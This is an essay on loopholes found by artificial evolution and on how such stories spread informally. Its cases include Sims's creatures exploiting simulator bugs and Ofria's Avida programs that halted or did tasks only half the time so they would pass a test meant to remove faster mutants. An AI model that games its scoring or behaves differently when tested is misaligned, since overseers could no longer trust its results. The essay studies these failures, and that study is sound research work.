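# How stories of loopholes found by artificial evolution were passed on by word of mouth and left out of papers

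## What a loophole in artificial evolution is, and why such stories were told aloud

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that improves candidate solutions to a problem by repeated copying, random variation and selection. Engineers have used such programs to design lenses, find gaits for legged robots and repair faulty software. Evolutionary computation is the field that builds and studies these programs, mostly to solve problems. It overlaps with artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in artificial systems, including programs that copy themselves. People in both fields tell stories about runs that produced an excellent score but a useless result, because the program found a way to score well that nobody had thought to rule out. By the usual account, these stories spread by word of mouth in laboratories and at conferences for decades, and few were published in journals.

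### How the algorithm works

The programmer first decides how to write down a candidate as data. For a walking robot, this might be a list of numbers that set when and how far each joint bends. The program creates a population of such lists, commonly at random, so nearly all of the first robots fall over or lie still. It then scores every candidate with the fitness function, which determines which candidates are copied into the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an intuitive fitness function for a legged robot, the distance it walks before it falls. The program makes more copies of high scorers than of low scorers, and deliberately varies the copies by altering some numbers or combining parts of two parents. It then scores the new population and repeats the process.

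If a random change lets a robot travel one centimetre further, that robot leaves more copies. Over enough rounds, these small gains can add up to a gait, even though nothing in this loop contains a theory of walking.

*Emergent Morphology* describes a modest experiment with animated figures whose task was to travel. The program gave each of 100 figures random gene values, dropped it into a flat, infinite world, ran the animation for 1,000 time steps and measured how far the figure had got from its starting point in any direction. The score also included secondary terms for what the head was doing. The program then ran 1,000 cycles, each time ranking the population by fitness and changing it by one individual, whereas the standard method updates the whole population in parallel.

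Some systems have no explicit fitness function. In much artificial-life work, self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves most successfully fill the machine. Lehman and colleagues use "digital evolution" for any evolution in software, with or without an explicit fitness function, whether for engineering or to study life. It is easier to see how things go wrong in engineering, where the researcher's intention enters the selection step only as a number. Anything that number leaves out has no effect on which candidates the program copies.

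### Two kinds of loophole

A loophole is a way to score well on the fitness function without doing what the researcher wanted. It can come about in two ways.

In the first, every calculation is correct, but the measure is a poor stand-in for the goal. Lehman and colleagues recount a case from lens design. An earlier search that did not use evolution had identified two families of designs as probably optimal. Christian Gagné and colleagues then evolved a design that beat both by a factor of two. It fully met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification included no limit on thickness, presumably because an optician would not have needed one.

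The second kind is a bug, where the simulator or the test computes something false and candidates that trigger the error score well. Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots, made of small cells, in a physics simulator. To save computing time, the simulator used larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells, and robots with only a few cells took over the population. In one of those large steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upward, which gave the robot free energy to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Speed over the ground was a reasonable goal, and the fault was in the simulated physics. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

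The line between a bad measure and a bug in the test is not always sharp. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The networks that scored best had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The experimenters had been presenting food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could be right every time by doing the opposite of what it had done last. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a bad measure, but it could equally be called a bug, since the experimenters fixed the test by shuffling the order.

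In each case, the unwanted solution was simpler than the wanted one. Reversing the last answer, for example, takes far less machinery than learning to recognise a mushroom. Lehman and colleagues make this point about measures in particular, and it partly explains why loopholes are so common, since a search that proceeds by small random changes tends to find simple solutions first.

### Peter Krčah's jumping creatures

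Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He saw the first loophole and closed it, but further evolution produced another that scored better.

His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Write $z_c(t)$ for the height of the centre of gravity at time $t$, and the score is

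$$F_1 = \max_t \; z_c(t).$$

This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, which is roughly what Krčah wanted. Occasionally it also produced tall towers that did not move.

If mass is spread evenly through the body (a simplification that does not come from Krčah), a creature 15 cm tall has its centre of gravity at about 7.5 cm when it stands still, and a 7 cm jump lifts that to 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 30 cm tall scores higher because its centre of gravity is at 15 cm from the start. The fitness function adds the starting height of the centre of gravity to the height gained by jumping, and does not distinguish between them. A taller block is also simpler than the joints, rudimentary muscles and timing needed for a jump.

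So Krčah took standing height out of the score. The program now noted which block was closest to the ground at the start, and the score was the greatest height that this block reached. With $b$ for that block,

$$F_2 = \max_t \; z_b(t).$$

The repair looks sound. A tower that stands still now scores about zero because its lowest block never leaves the floor, while a real 7 cm jump scores about 7 cm.

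Some of the evolved creatures were extremely tall and, surprisingly, scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krčah watched them, he found that they were toppling head first instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin vertical pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, and as the head fell, the foot swung up and over. The score was the height of the block that had started lowest, which was the foot.

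The second function picks its block once, at the start, and tracks that block from then on. It relies on the unwritten assumption that the part of a body that starts at the bottom stays there. When a pole turns upside down, its foot can end up nearly as high as the pole is long. Tall bodies therefore scored well again, provided they fell over. If the tenfold gain is over jumps of 7 cm, the foot was rising to about 70 cm, which is hard to reach by jumping with a leg but easy for a long pole that tips over.

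The first repair failed because both scores replaced "jump" with the height of some point on the body, and the easiest way to get a point high up is to have a tall body. It only changed which point was measured, so tall bodies still had an advantage. Scoring whichever block is lowest at each moment would rule out the somersault, because the whole creature would have to be off the ground. But it might well let a tall creature score by snatching its foot upward faster than it falls, which would clear the floor for an instant without a jump. The account in the 2018 collection ends with the somersault and gives no third score.

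As far as the account goes, Krčah's simulator worked properly throughout, so both of his loopholes are failures of the measure. The somersaulting poles first appeared as a very good result in a column of figures, and became a story only after somebody looked at the creatures.

### The claim that most stories never reached print

Lehman and colleagues gave the best-known account of what became of such stories when they gathered 32 anecdotes from the researchers involved. They wrote that some unexpected results had appeared in print, but that most anecdotes had spread "only through word of mouth", as entertainment in research groups, at conferences and during talks. They kept that passage in the 2020 journal version. By their account, a researcher would usually notice the loophole, be annoyed or amused, fix it and go on to the experiment that the paper would describe, because a bug found on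 the way to a result seldom seemed to be a result itself.

The stories were useful in arguments with skeptics. Biologists and other outsiders often doubted that evolution in a computer could teach them anything, because it was only a simulation. According to Lehman and colleagues, these arguments often took place outside published papers, in informal talk and in replies to reviewers, and people who worked on digital evolution commonly answered with a story. An anecdote about a program that had done something its author did not foresee made the point quickly. But it was weak evidence, as Lehman and colleagues concede, because the listener had no document to check.

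In the introduction of the 2018 version, they claim that most cases went unpublished, and they cite four works as exceptions. Near the end they make a much stronger claim, that the phenomenon is common knowledge among experienced researchers but "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". The two claims can't both be literally true, since the four exceptions are themselves literature. The stronger sentence may be loose writing, or it may mean that nobody had treated loopholes as a subject in their own right. That would be a different complaint from most cases going unpublished, and testing both requires a finer distinction than whether a case was published.

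Three classes are enough to sort these stories. A story is *unpublished* if no citable written account of it exists from around the time of the experiment, so that people pass it on in conversation, lab meetings, teaching and talks until someone writes it down years later. It is *published in passing* if the researchers mentioned it in print only as an aside, perhaps to warn others or to explain why they changed the fitness function. It is *published as a finding* if the loophole is among the results the paper was written to report, so that a reader could learn of it from the title, the abstract or a passage arguing what it means.

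Krčah's poles could have fallen into any of the three categories. If he had laughed about them with colleagues and printed only the score that finally worked, the story would be unpublished. If he had explained in one sentence that he dropped the first score because poles did well on it, the story would have been published in passing. If he had written a paper arguing that any jumping score tied to a single body part will favour tall bodies, the story would have been published as a finding.

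The results section of *Emergent Morphology* has a real example of the middle class, or something close to it. Every population got better at travelling, but often through rough use of the head, which some figures swung wildly to shift their weight and others used as a foot. The text introduces this by remarking that there was "no lack of amusement", then discusses how hard it is to choose weights for the several terms of a score. The amusement was recorded in print this time, but a researcher looking for work on faulty fitness functions would have had little reason to look in a study of animated figures.

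This is why the middle class matters so much to the argument. A handful of asides is enough to refute the claim that loopholes were nowhere in the literature. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the field failed to learn from them, because asides scattered through papers on other subjects are hard to find and nobody counts them. If loopholes regularly appeared as findings, both claims would be doubtful.

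Sorting a case requires reading what its author wrote at the time, not just a later retelling. Krčah contributed to the 2018 collection, so its version of the jumping creatures is a first-hand account, but a late one. For this story, the collection cites a conference paper that Krčah published in 2008. The citation identifies the experiment but does not settle whether the paper described the towers and the somersaults. The abstract of his thesis on evolving such creatures, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), is devoted to a new algorithm and its better performance on every task he tested, and does not mention a loophole. If the thesis mentions the somersaulting poles at all, it does so in passing.

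## Karl Sims's virtual creatures: a warning in the paper and the cheats on an outtakes reel

Krčah's jumping creatures built on Karl Sims's work at the parallel computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Sims's creatures are among the best-known products of artificial evolution, and people still tell stories about how the early ones went wrong. They are a good first test of the word-of-mouth account because so much of the original material survives. Sims (1994) presents a four-minute film of the results in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* and lists two technical papers from the same year. "Evolving Virtual Creatures", from the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, covers swimming, walking, jumping and following a light. "Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition", from the conference Artificial Life IV, covers pairs of creatures competing for a cube.

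### Bodies and controllers evolved together

A creature was a set of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints. The program stored it as a directed graph, which is a set of nodes linked by arrows. Each node described the dimensions of one kind of block, the type of joint that attached it to its parent, and how far that joint could turn. Each arrow was an instruction to attach another block at a given place. An arrow could lead back to its own node, so one node could produce a chain of similar blocks.

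Each node contained a smaller graph that described part of the controller. Sensors supplied joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light. Simple units added signals, compared them or generated oscillations, and their outputs set the forces at the joints. When the program copied a leg, it also copied the part of the controller belonging to that leg.

Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for bodies they designed themselves. Sims evolved the body too, so a creature could gain speed from its shape as well as its movement.

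A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations. The program tested each creature for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth and filled the remaining places with their offspring. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors. Sims thought watching the individual tests would take too much patience, so he inspected the winners at the end of each run instead.

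### Tall bodies that fell over

Sims is a co-author of the 2018 collection, so it gives a first-hand account, written 24 years later. According to Lehman and colleagues, when Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during the ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

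A rough calculation (not one of Sims's) shows why this worked. Take a uniform pole of height $h$ whose foot stays where it is. When the pole topples, its centre of mass ends up $h/2$ to one side, so over a test of length $T$ its average horizontal speed is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{h}{2T}.$$

In a ten-second test, a pole with no joints or controller scores 0.5 metres per second if it is 10 metres long and 1 metre per second if it is 20 metres long.

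The fix was to make creatures fall before the test began. The program first ran the simulation without friction or joint forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Without joint forces a creature could not hold itself up, and without friction its legs would presumably slide out from under it. Unlike Krčah's first repair, this removed the energy that made height useful.

Sims described this fix and the reason for it in the SIGGRAPH paper. He wrote that on land it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from simply falling over to reach high speeds, but he did not say that any creature had done so.

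The competition paper has a similar passage. There, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and the score depended on how close each was to it after eight seconds. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the final distances, the first creature's score was

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}.$$

A tall creature could do well by toppling onto the cube. Sims again let each body settle, and then placed it behind an imaginary sloping plane that leaned away from the cube. He pushed the creature forward until it touched both the plane and the ground, so a taller creature had to start further back. With the plane at 45 degrees, an upright pole gains nothing from extra height, because each extra metre moves its starting point back a metre and lets its top reach a metre further forward when it falls. With a steeper plane, height would still be an advantage.

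Sims called falling onto the cube an "inelegant strategy" and claimed only that the arrangement helped to prevent it. In his results, some creatures still reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube. He lists this controlled fall as one method among several, alongside crawling, rolling and walking to the cube.

### Energy from errors in the physics

Two further loopholes came from bugs in the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, when Sims was evolving swimmers, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator at that stage used the Euler method, the simplest way of computing motion step by step. It calculates the forces at one instant and then moves the bodies as if those forces and the bodies' speeds will stay the same until the next.

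This is a fair approximation for slow movements and a bad one for fast ones. Suppose a part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency $\omega$, and the simulator takes steps of length $\Delta t$. The true energy $E$ stays constant, but under the textbook Euler method it grows at every step:

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2\right) E_n.$$

If $\omega\Delta t$ is 0.01, the energy rises by about 10% over a thousand steps, which nobody would notice. If $\omega\Delta t$ is 0.5, the energy rises by 25% at each step and reaches about nine times its correct value after ten steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the error has the same source.

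Small limbs could shake faster than large ones because Sims set a joint's maximum strength in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it joined, while their mass grew with volume. Halving a limb in every dimension therefore doubled the force available per unit of mass.

Lehman and colleagues say only that Sims patched the bug. His 1994 papers describe a different integration method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which computes the forces several times within a step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. Switching to this method was very probably how he stopped the swimmers from twitching. Sims did not mention the earlier Euler version in either paper.

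The other bug affected jumping. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own blocks together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. In reality, two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite force, so they cannot lift the body's centre of mass unless the body also pushes on the ground. The simulator must have produced either an unbalanced force or energy that no muscle had supplied, but the 2018 account does not specify which.

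That account doesn't describe the fix either. The published simulator let joined blocks overlap, used trimmed shapes when checking them for collisions, and shortened the time step if a new overlap went too deep. Any of these might have been the fix, or they might all have been there from the beginning.

### The warning and the outtakes

Both papers contain the same warning in the section on physical simulation. Sims wrote that the physics has to be reasonably accurate because any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that this could be a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. Presumably he knew it was amusing because he had watched it happen. But he gave no examples, and the results sections don't mention twitching or colliding corners.

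Sims described some other precautions in the same way. The swimming score gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a creature could not do well with a single push at the start. It also used the distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles earned little. Readers can't tell from the text whether he added these precautions after seeing creatures exploit the loopholes or thought of them in advance.

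On his page for the 1994 video, Sims points to "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes showing unexpected methods of cheating that he had found. He gives no date for the outtakes, so they do not establish what an outsider could have seen in 1994. Lehman and colleagues also printed still frames of a tall creature falling and somersaulting, with a link to a video of it.

Film is better evidence than memory that such creatures existed. It is less useful for explaining them, because a viewer can see a creature twitch through the water but can't tell that the integration method is at fault. The main source for that explanation is the 2018 account. It matches the 1994 papers on the two points where they can be compared, the ten-second test and the settling period, which is some reason to trust it on the Euler method.

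### Hayles on the designer's part in the result

One of the bugs had appeared in print in some form long before 2018, in an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. She wrote about Sims's creatures in *The Power of Simulation* after watching his videotape. The humanities journal *Critical Inquiry* published the essay as "Simulated Narratives" in autumn 1999, according to the publication list *Articles*.

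Hayles asks why people who know they are watching a computer program still cheer for the winners. As part of her answer, she argues that Sims's intentions are implicit in the fitness function and become explicit when he steps in to encourage "interesting" creatures and rule out "inelegant" ones. An adequate account of the simulation therefore has to include the designer and the viewer as well as the program.

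This affects how researchers should report loopholes. If the walking creatures walk partly because Sims stopped them from falling, the settling period helped cause the result, and a reader who skips it will give too much credit to the unaided search. Hayles could make the argument because Sims had published his precautions, so her essay is also evidence that an attentive outsider could find them.

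She is less reliable on what happened. She reports that some creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them, exploiting a bug in the conservation of momentum. Neither of Sims's papers describes this, and she cites no page for it. Her account resembles the case of the colliding corners, but those threw creatures upward, and she describes locomotion. The paddles may come from the tape or from conversation, since she thanks Nicholas Gessler, who had obtained the tape from Sims, for years of discussion and for many of the essay's ideas.

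She also cites the competition paper for creatures that "evolved to exceptionally tall statures" and controlled the cube by falling on it. On that page, Sims describes this only as a strategy he wanted to prevent. She describes his sloping plane as a formula for height, and later says he limited how tall the creatures could get, which neither paper mentions. None of this damages her argument, but her account, published only five years later, presents a strategy Sims guarded against as one that evolved. It may well have evolved, but her citation doesn't support the claim.

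### What later builders printed

Later researchers who evolved virtual creatures had the same kinds of problems, and some wrote about them at length. In 1999 and early 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs, using a commercial physics engine made by their employer, MathEngine. They reported in their 2001 paper, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, that a reward for moving forward was "surprisingly difficult to get right".

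When Taylor and Massey scored swimmers by how far their centre of mass moved, they often got creatures that gave one push and coasted to a halt. These beat most of the random creatures in the early generations and took over, and the population could not then easily evolve repeated strokes. Sims's remedy, giving more weight to the later part of the test, helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried several other measures, including the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least. They concluded that, whatever the fitness function, there often seemed to be some way to score highly without the behaviour they had hoped for. They thought a more detailed function could rule out each trick, but they had wanted to specify the behaviour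 only in general terms and leave the details to the program.

Taylor and Massey also had trouble with the physics. Some creatures moved too violently for the engine to handle at the chosen time step, and numerical errors built up until the parts flew off in random directions, as if the body had exploded. They counted the engine's warnings for each creature, stopped the test when there were too many, and also checked for impossibly high speeds. In their abstract, they listed discussing the pitfalls of ready-made physics engines as one of the article's purposes. By the three classes set out earlier, the exploding creatures were published as a finding, or very nearly so, and the discussion of fitness functions is much more than an aside.

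The zoologist Thomas Ray had described the same explosions in 2000, in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, and put them to use. He worked with a derivative of Sims's system and chose as parents the creatures he found beautiful or strange. One creature, made of six flat panels and twelve bars, was almost motionless, so he bred it for movement. When a descendant exploded, he noted that an explosion was a kind of motion, selected that creature, and reduced the tendency over the following generations. The final creature scatters its parts in a whirl and then pulls them back into place. Ray also reported that creatures moved unnaturally fast in water. He usually ran the system without collision detection, so several blocks could occupy the same space, and the program applied full drag to each of them. He left the flaw in place because he wanted striking movement and didn't need accurate physics.

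Soft-robot research is a less settled case. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues complained that evolved bodies had not become obviously more complex in the nearly two decades since Sims, and suggested this might be because most researchers built them from rigid pieces. The robots that vibrated across the ground by sinking into it between time steps come from this line of research, but the explanation of how they moved comes from the 2018 collection, which Cheney and his co-authors helped to write.

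In 1994 Sims published a rule that addresses much the same problem, shortening the time step to limit how far a body could sink into the ground. He did not connect the rule to any creature that had exploited its absence. Soft bodies are simulated differently, so the rule might not have carried over. Still, a researcher who read it would have learned a technical detail about collisions and nothing about what evolving creatures might do without the rule.

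Sims's papers state the general lesson plainly and give two specific precautions against falling, so the loopholes that involved falling were published in passing from the start. Only the general warning covered the twitching swimmers and the colliding corners, and apart from Hayles's description of the paddles, no comparable written account of them appeared until 2018. The details that would have made the warning persuasive, namely which creatures had exploited loopholes and how, circulated as folklore.

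## Organisms that stopped replicating when tested, and other stories left out of papers

Sims published a warning in 1994 but left out most of the creatures that prompted it. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, set up a test to stop self-copying programs from getting faster, but they evolved to pass the test and got faster anyway. A magazine published part of the story in 2005, and the fullest account is in the 2018 collection.

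### How Avida's organisms earn speed

Ofria worked with Avida, an artificial-life platform that he, Christoph Adami and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each digital organism in Avida is a short program whose list of instructions serves as its genome. To reproduce, the organism copies this list into new memory one instruction at a time, and mutations alter some of the copies. Avida has no explicit fitness function, so the organisms that copy themselves fastest crowd out the rest.

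An organism can speed up by needing fewer steps for each copy or by getting more processor time. Avida supplies numbers to the organisms and gives bonus processor time to those that perform certain tasks with them, such as adding two together. If $M$ is the speed at which Avida runs an organism and $G$ is the number of steps the organism takes to make one copy, its replication rate is

$$f = \frac{M}{G}.$$

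A task that doubles $M$ therefore almost doubles the replication rate, as long as the task's instructions add little to $G$. Adami compared this arrangement to how microbes get energy from chemical reactions, as O'Neill (2003) reported in *Digital Evolution*, a feature in *PLoS Biology*.

### Deleting every mutant that got faster

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, which damage many of their copies. A Caltech press release explained that under those conditions, a slower replicator can beat a faster one if mutations harm it less on average. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest."

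A simplified model shows how the two advantages trade off. Suppose each copy carries $U$ mutations on average, a fraction $h$ of mutations are fatal, and the rest do nothing. The share of copies that survive is then about $e^{-hU}$, and the population grows at the rate

$$r = f\,e^{-hU}.$$

Suppose organism A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as organism B, but 80% of mutations kill A's offspring and only 40% kill B's. At half a mutation per copy, the relative growth rates are 1.00 for A and 0.82 for B. At two mutations per copy, they are 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B, so B outcompetes A despite copying itself more slowly.

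So a population can improve by copying faster (a higher $f$) or by becoming more robust (a lower $h$). Ofria wanted to see the effect of robustness alone, so he tried to stop $f$ from rising. According to Lehman and colleagues, he configured Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise it stayed in the population.

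Replication rates were constant at first, then started to climb. After some confusion, Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test, and they had evolved to halt when they received those numbers. Such an organism appeared not to replicate in the test, so the rule, which removed only mutants that were faster than their parents, left it in the population. There it received other numbers, did its tasks and copied itself more quickly than before.

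Selection could produce this behavior without anything like an intention to deceive. Avida deleted any mutant that was faster on both sets of numbers, so faster mutants could leave offspring only if their code behaved differently on the test numbers. Plausibly, a mutation first made an organism halt on the test numbers, which would have done it little harm in ordinary life, where it seldom met them. After that, the test could not have detected any later mutation that made its descendants faster.

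### Doing the task half the time

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population. This helped, but replication rates still went up. The organisms now did the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program can do this without a random-number generator of its own, for instance by adding two numbers only when the first is odd.

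The following model is an illustration and does not come from Ofria. Suppose an organism does a task with probability $p$ each time it has the chance, and that the test catches it if it does the task there. It passes with probability $1-p$ and then gets the benefit in ordinary life with probability $p$. The chance of both is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals one quarter. At $p = 0.9$ or $p = 0.1$ it is only 0.09. An organism that always does the task never gets through, and one that never does it has nothing to gain by getting through. Lehman and colleagues use the same middle case as their example, an organism that does a task half the time and has a 50% chance of slipping past.

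The model leaves out how often the test took place. By Ofria's account, the test ran only when there was a mutation, so an organism that survived it once could pass its program on to exact copies, which faced no test until one of them mutated. If Avida had tested every newborn organism, a task that doubled an organism's speed would have been a net disadvantage, because half the offspring would die and the survivors would average 1.5 times the old speed, for a net rate of 0.75 times the old rate.

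Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer behave differently when tested, because there was no separate test environment. Doing a task only half the time no longer helped either, because any speed it brought would show up in the record.

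Lehman and colleagues classify the story as a case of badly chosen measures. The repeated inputs look more like a mistake in the set-up, but the organisms evaded the test a second time after Ofria had corrected that mistake. By then his test fairly sampled ordinary conditions, and it still failed because one sample is unreliable when an organism's behaviour varies.

### A magazine printed it in 2005

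For the research behind this story, the collection cites a 2001 *Nature* paper by Wilke, Wang and colleagues, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, which reports the survival of the flattest. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor, with one population in each pair at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then let the two compete at a range of mutation rates, and in every case the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

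They do not mention deleting faster mutants in their abstract. Ofria's test might have been useful in the competitions, since a lucky improvement in either competitor would spoil the comparison, but this is only a guess. *Nature* received the paper in December 2000, but the science writer Carl Zimmer (2005), telling Ofria's story in the magazine *Discover*, placed it "not long ago". If he was right, the organisms probably evaded the test after the paper was finished, so its authors had nothing to leave out.

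Zimmer's article was the magazine's February cover story, according to his January blog post, *Aliens Invade East Lansing* (2005). The article covers the first half of the episode. Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped digital organisms from adapting, so he tested each mutant and killed those with beneficial mutations. The organisms kept improving, and he eventually found that they were responding to the numbers he used in the test. He told Zimmer that their policy was "Let's play dead". The article ends the story with Ofria's rueful remark that he can't get them to stop adapting, and leaves out the randomised inputs and the fix.

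The two versions also differ on what the organisms did. In Zimmer's version they stopped processing numbers, which would have lost them their bonus and returned them to an ordinary speed, while in the collection's they stopped replicating. Either behavior would have passed the test as the collection describes it. Ofria co-wrote the collection, whereas Zimmer was paraphrasing him, but Zimmer wrote much closer to the time. Neither account shows which version is right.

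So a written account that named the researcher and quoted him existed 13 years before the collection. TeachEngineering's *Evolution of Digital Organisms*, a handout for a lesson on artificial life, assigns the article as reading. The story doesn't fit any of the three classes exactly. It is closest to a story published in passing, except that a journalist published it.

The general hazard was also in print, though Adami, like Sims, described it without giving an example. He told O'Neill that in Avida's early days his team would leave the system running overnight and find "weird things" the next morning, because a bug had steered evolution. He said the hard part of the next five years was getting to know the system well enough.

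A related experiment was published. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State, told O'Neill in 2003 that his group was testing each mutation before it could enter a population, to find out how much neutral and harmful mutations mattered. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) reported in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* that populations adapted less well when harmful mutations were disallowed, because some of them led to later improvements. The design resembles Ofria's, but organisms should be much less likely to evolve ways to evade the test. Deleting slower mutants works in the same direction as natural selection, so an organism gains little by hiding a defect. Ofria was deleting mutants that selection favoured, so any that escaped had a large advantage.

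The Avida researchers did publish some surprises. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how organisms evolved to compare two binary numbers digit by digit, a function for which the shortest program Ofria could write was 19 lines long. The function evolved in 23 of 50 populations, by a different route each time. Two of these routes included a mutation that halved fitness. This was as unexpected as the organisms that played dead, which had only got in the way of what Ofria was studying, but it answered the question the researchers were investigating, and they published it in *Nature*.

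### Carbon atoms on a single point

Ofria had a research programme that could have produced a paper, but William Punch, also at Michigan State, lost his. According to Lehman and colleagues, Punch worked with physicists who were looking for a new low-energy structure of carbon, something like a buckyball, which is a closed cage of 60 atoms. An evolutionary algorithm proposed arrangements of atoms, and the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms calculated their energy. Arrangements with lower energy scored better.

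The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by placing all the atoms on the same point. The collection does not explain why the model rewarded this, but a model could do so if its formula, which physicists had fitted to ordinary distances, still lowered the energy slightly for each pair of atoms at a distance of zero. In a real buckyball, each of the 60 atoms bonds to three neighbours, which makes 90 bonds, whereas 60 atoms form 1,770 pairs. Stacked atoms would therefore have less energy than a real buckyball if each pair lowered the energy by more than about 5% as much as a normal bond does. Physicists studying real carbon would have no reason to try a distance of zero, so a model could pass all their checks and still have this fault.

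The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the case. The physicists patched the model, but the next run again produced excellent energies by breaking another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The collection doesn't give a date, a reference or the physicists' names. The exchange of questions is neat, as if somebody had told the story many times, and the account comes from only one side of the quarrel. That is no reason to think it didn't happen, but this story has less evidence beyond memory than any other here. The collaboration broke up over its second set of results, which explains the lack of evidence, since the collaborators were then unlikely to write those results up.

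### A move that crashed the other players

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students entered programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry used a neural network evolved with SANE, a method David Moriarty and Miikkulainen had applied to the board game Othello.

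The network took the board as input and gave the coordinates of its next move as output. Its output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates, which made it easy to choose a square extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that made such a move immediately, because doing so won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

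An exponential unit needs an input of only 10 to output $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A square board with sides that long has about 485 million cells, and storing each in one byte takes 485 megabytes, far more memory than an ordinary desktop computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed almost no extra memory and could have gone on to win, since a stone 22,000 squares away doesn't help make five in a row.

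The network could only have evolved this habit by playing against programs that crashed, so its author must have had some of the rival entries, or programs like them, to train it against. The collection doesn't identify these programs or name the author. It cites papers on the Othello method. The omission seems innocent, since a student project usually ends with a mark and nobody expects a journal article about it.

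### Robots that walked up walls

Miikkulainen's group also made *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives* (NERO), a video game in which robots evolve while the player trains them. Players could put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up walls and over them, because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine NERO was built on. The team closed the loophole, and the robots went back to walking round the walls.

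The version released in 2005 no longer had the fault, and its players had no way to know there had been one. Kenneth Stanley, Bobby Bryant and Miikkulainen published a paper on the game that year, and the collection cites it for how the robots evolve. A bug report to the makers of Torque about the wall-walking might have helped other developers more than a mention in a paper on neural networks.

### An arm with no working main motor

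In the story of the robot arm, by contrast, the first sign of trouble was a bad result. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to steer a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that the change had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. It reached them by repeatedly moving its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little each time.

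Lehman and colleagues attribute the turn to inertia, but inertia alone is not enough. On a frictionless base, moving the elbow back would undo the turn made by moving it out, whatever the speeds. The base must have resisted gentle forces and turned under sudden ones, as it would with friction, or else the simulated physics had a second fault.

This was not a loophole by the definition used so far, because the arm did what the researchers wanted and reached the target in spite of a bug. The story also may not belong among the unpublished ones. The collection introduces it as a result "noted in" Moriarty and Miikkulainen's 1996 conference paper, which suggests they mentioned it at the time. The paper's title is about avoiding obstacles, so if they did mention the broken motor there, they did so in passing.

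Pierre Ecarlat and colleagues later used an evolutionary algorithm to collect many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the algorithm produced movements in which the arm struck the box so that the fingers sprang open and closed around it. The collection cites a workshop paper for the original experiment and gives its own account of the follow-up, with a video.

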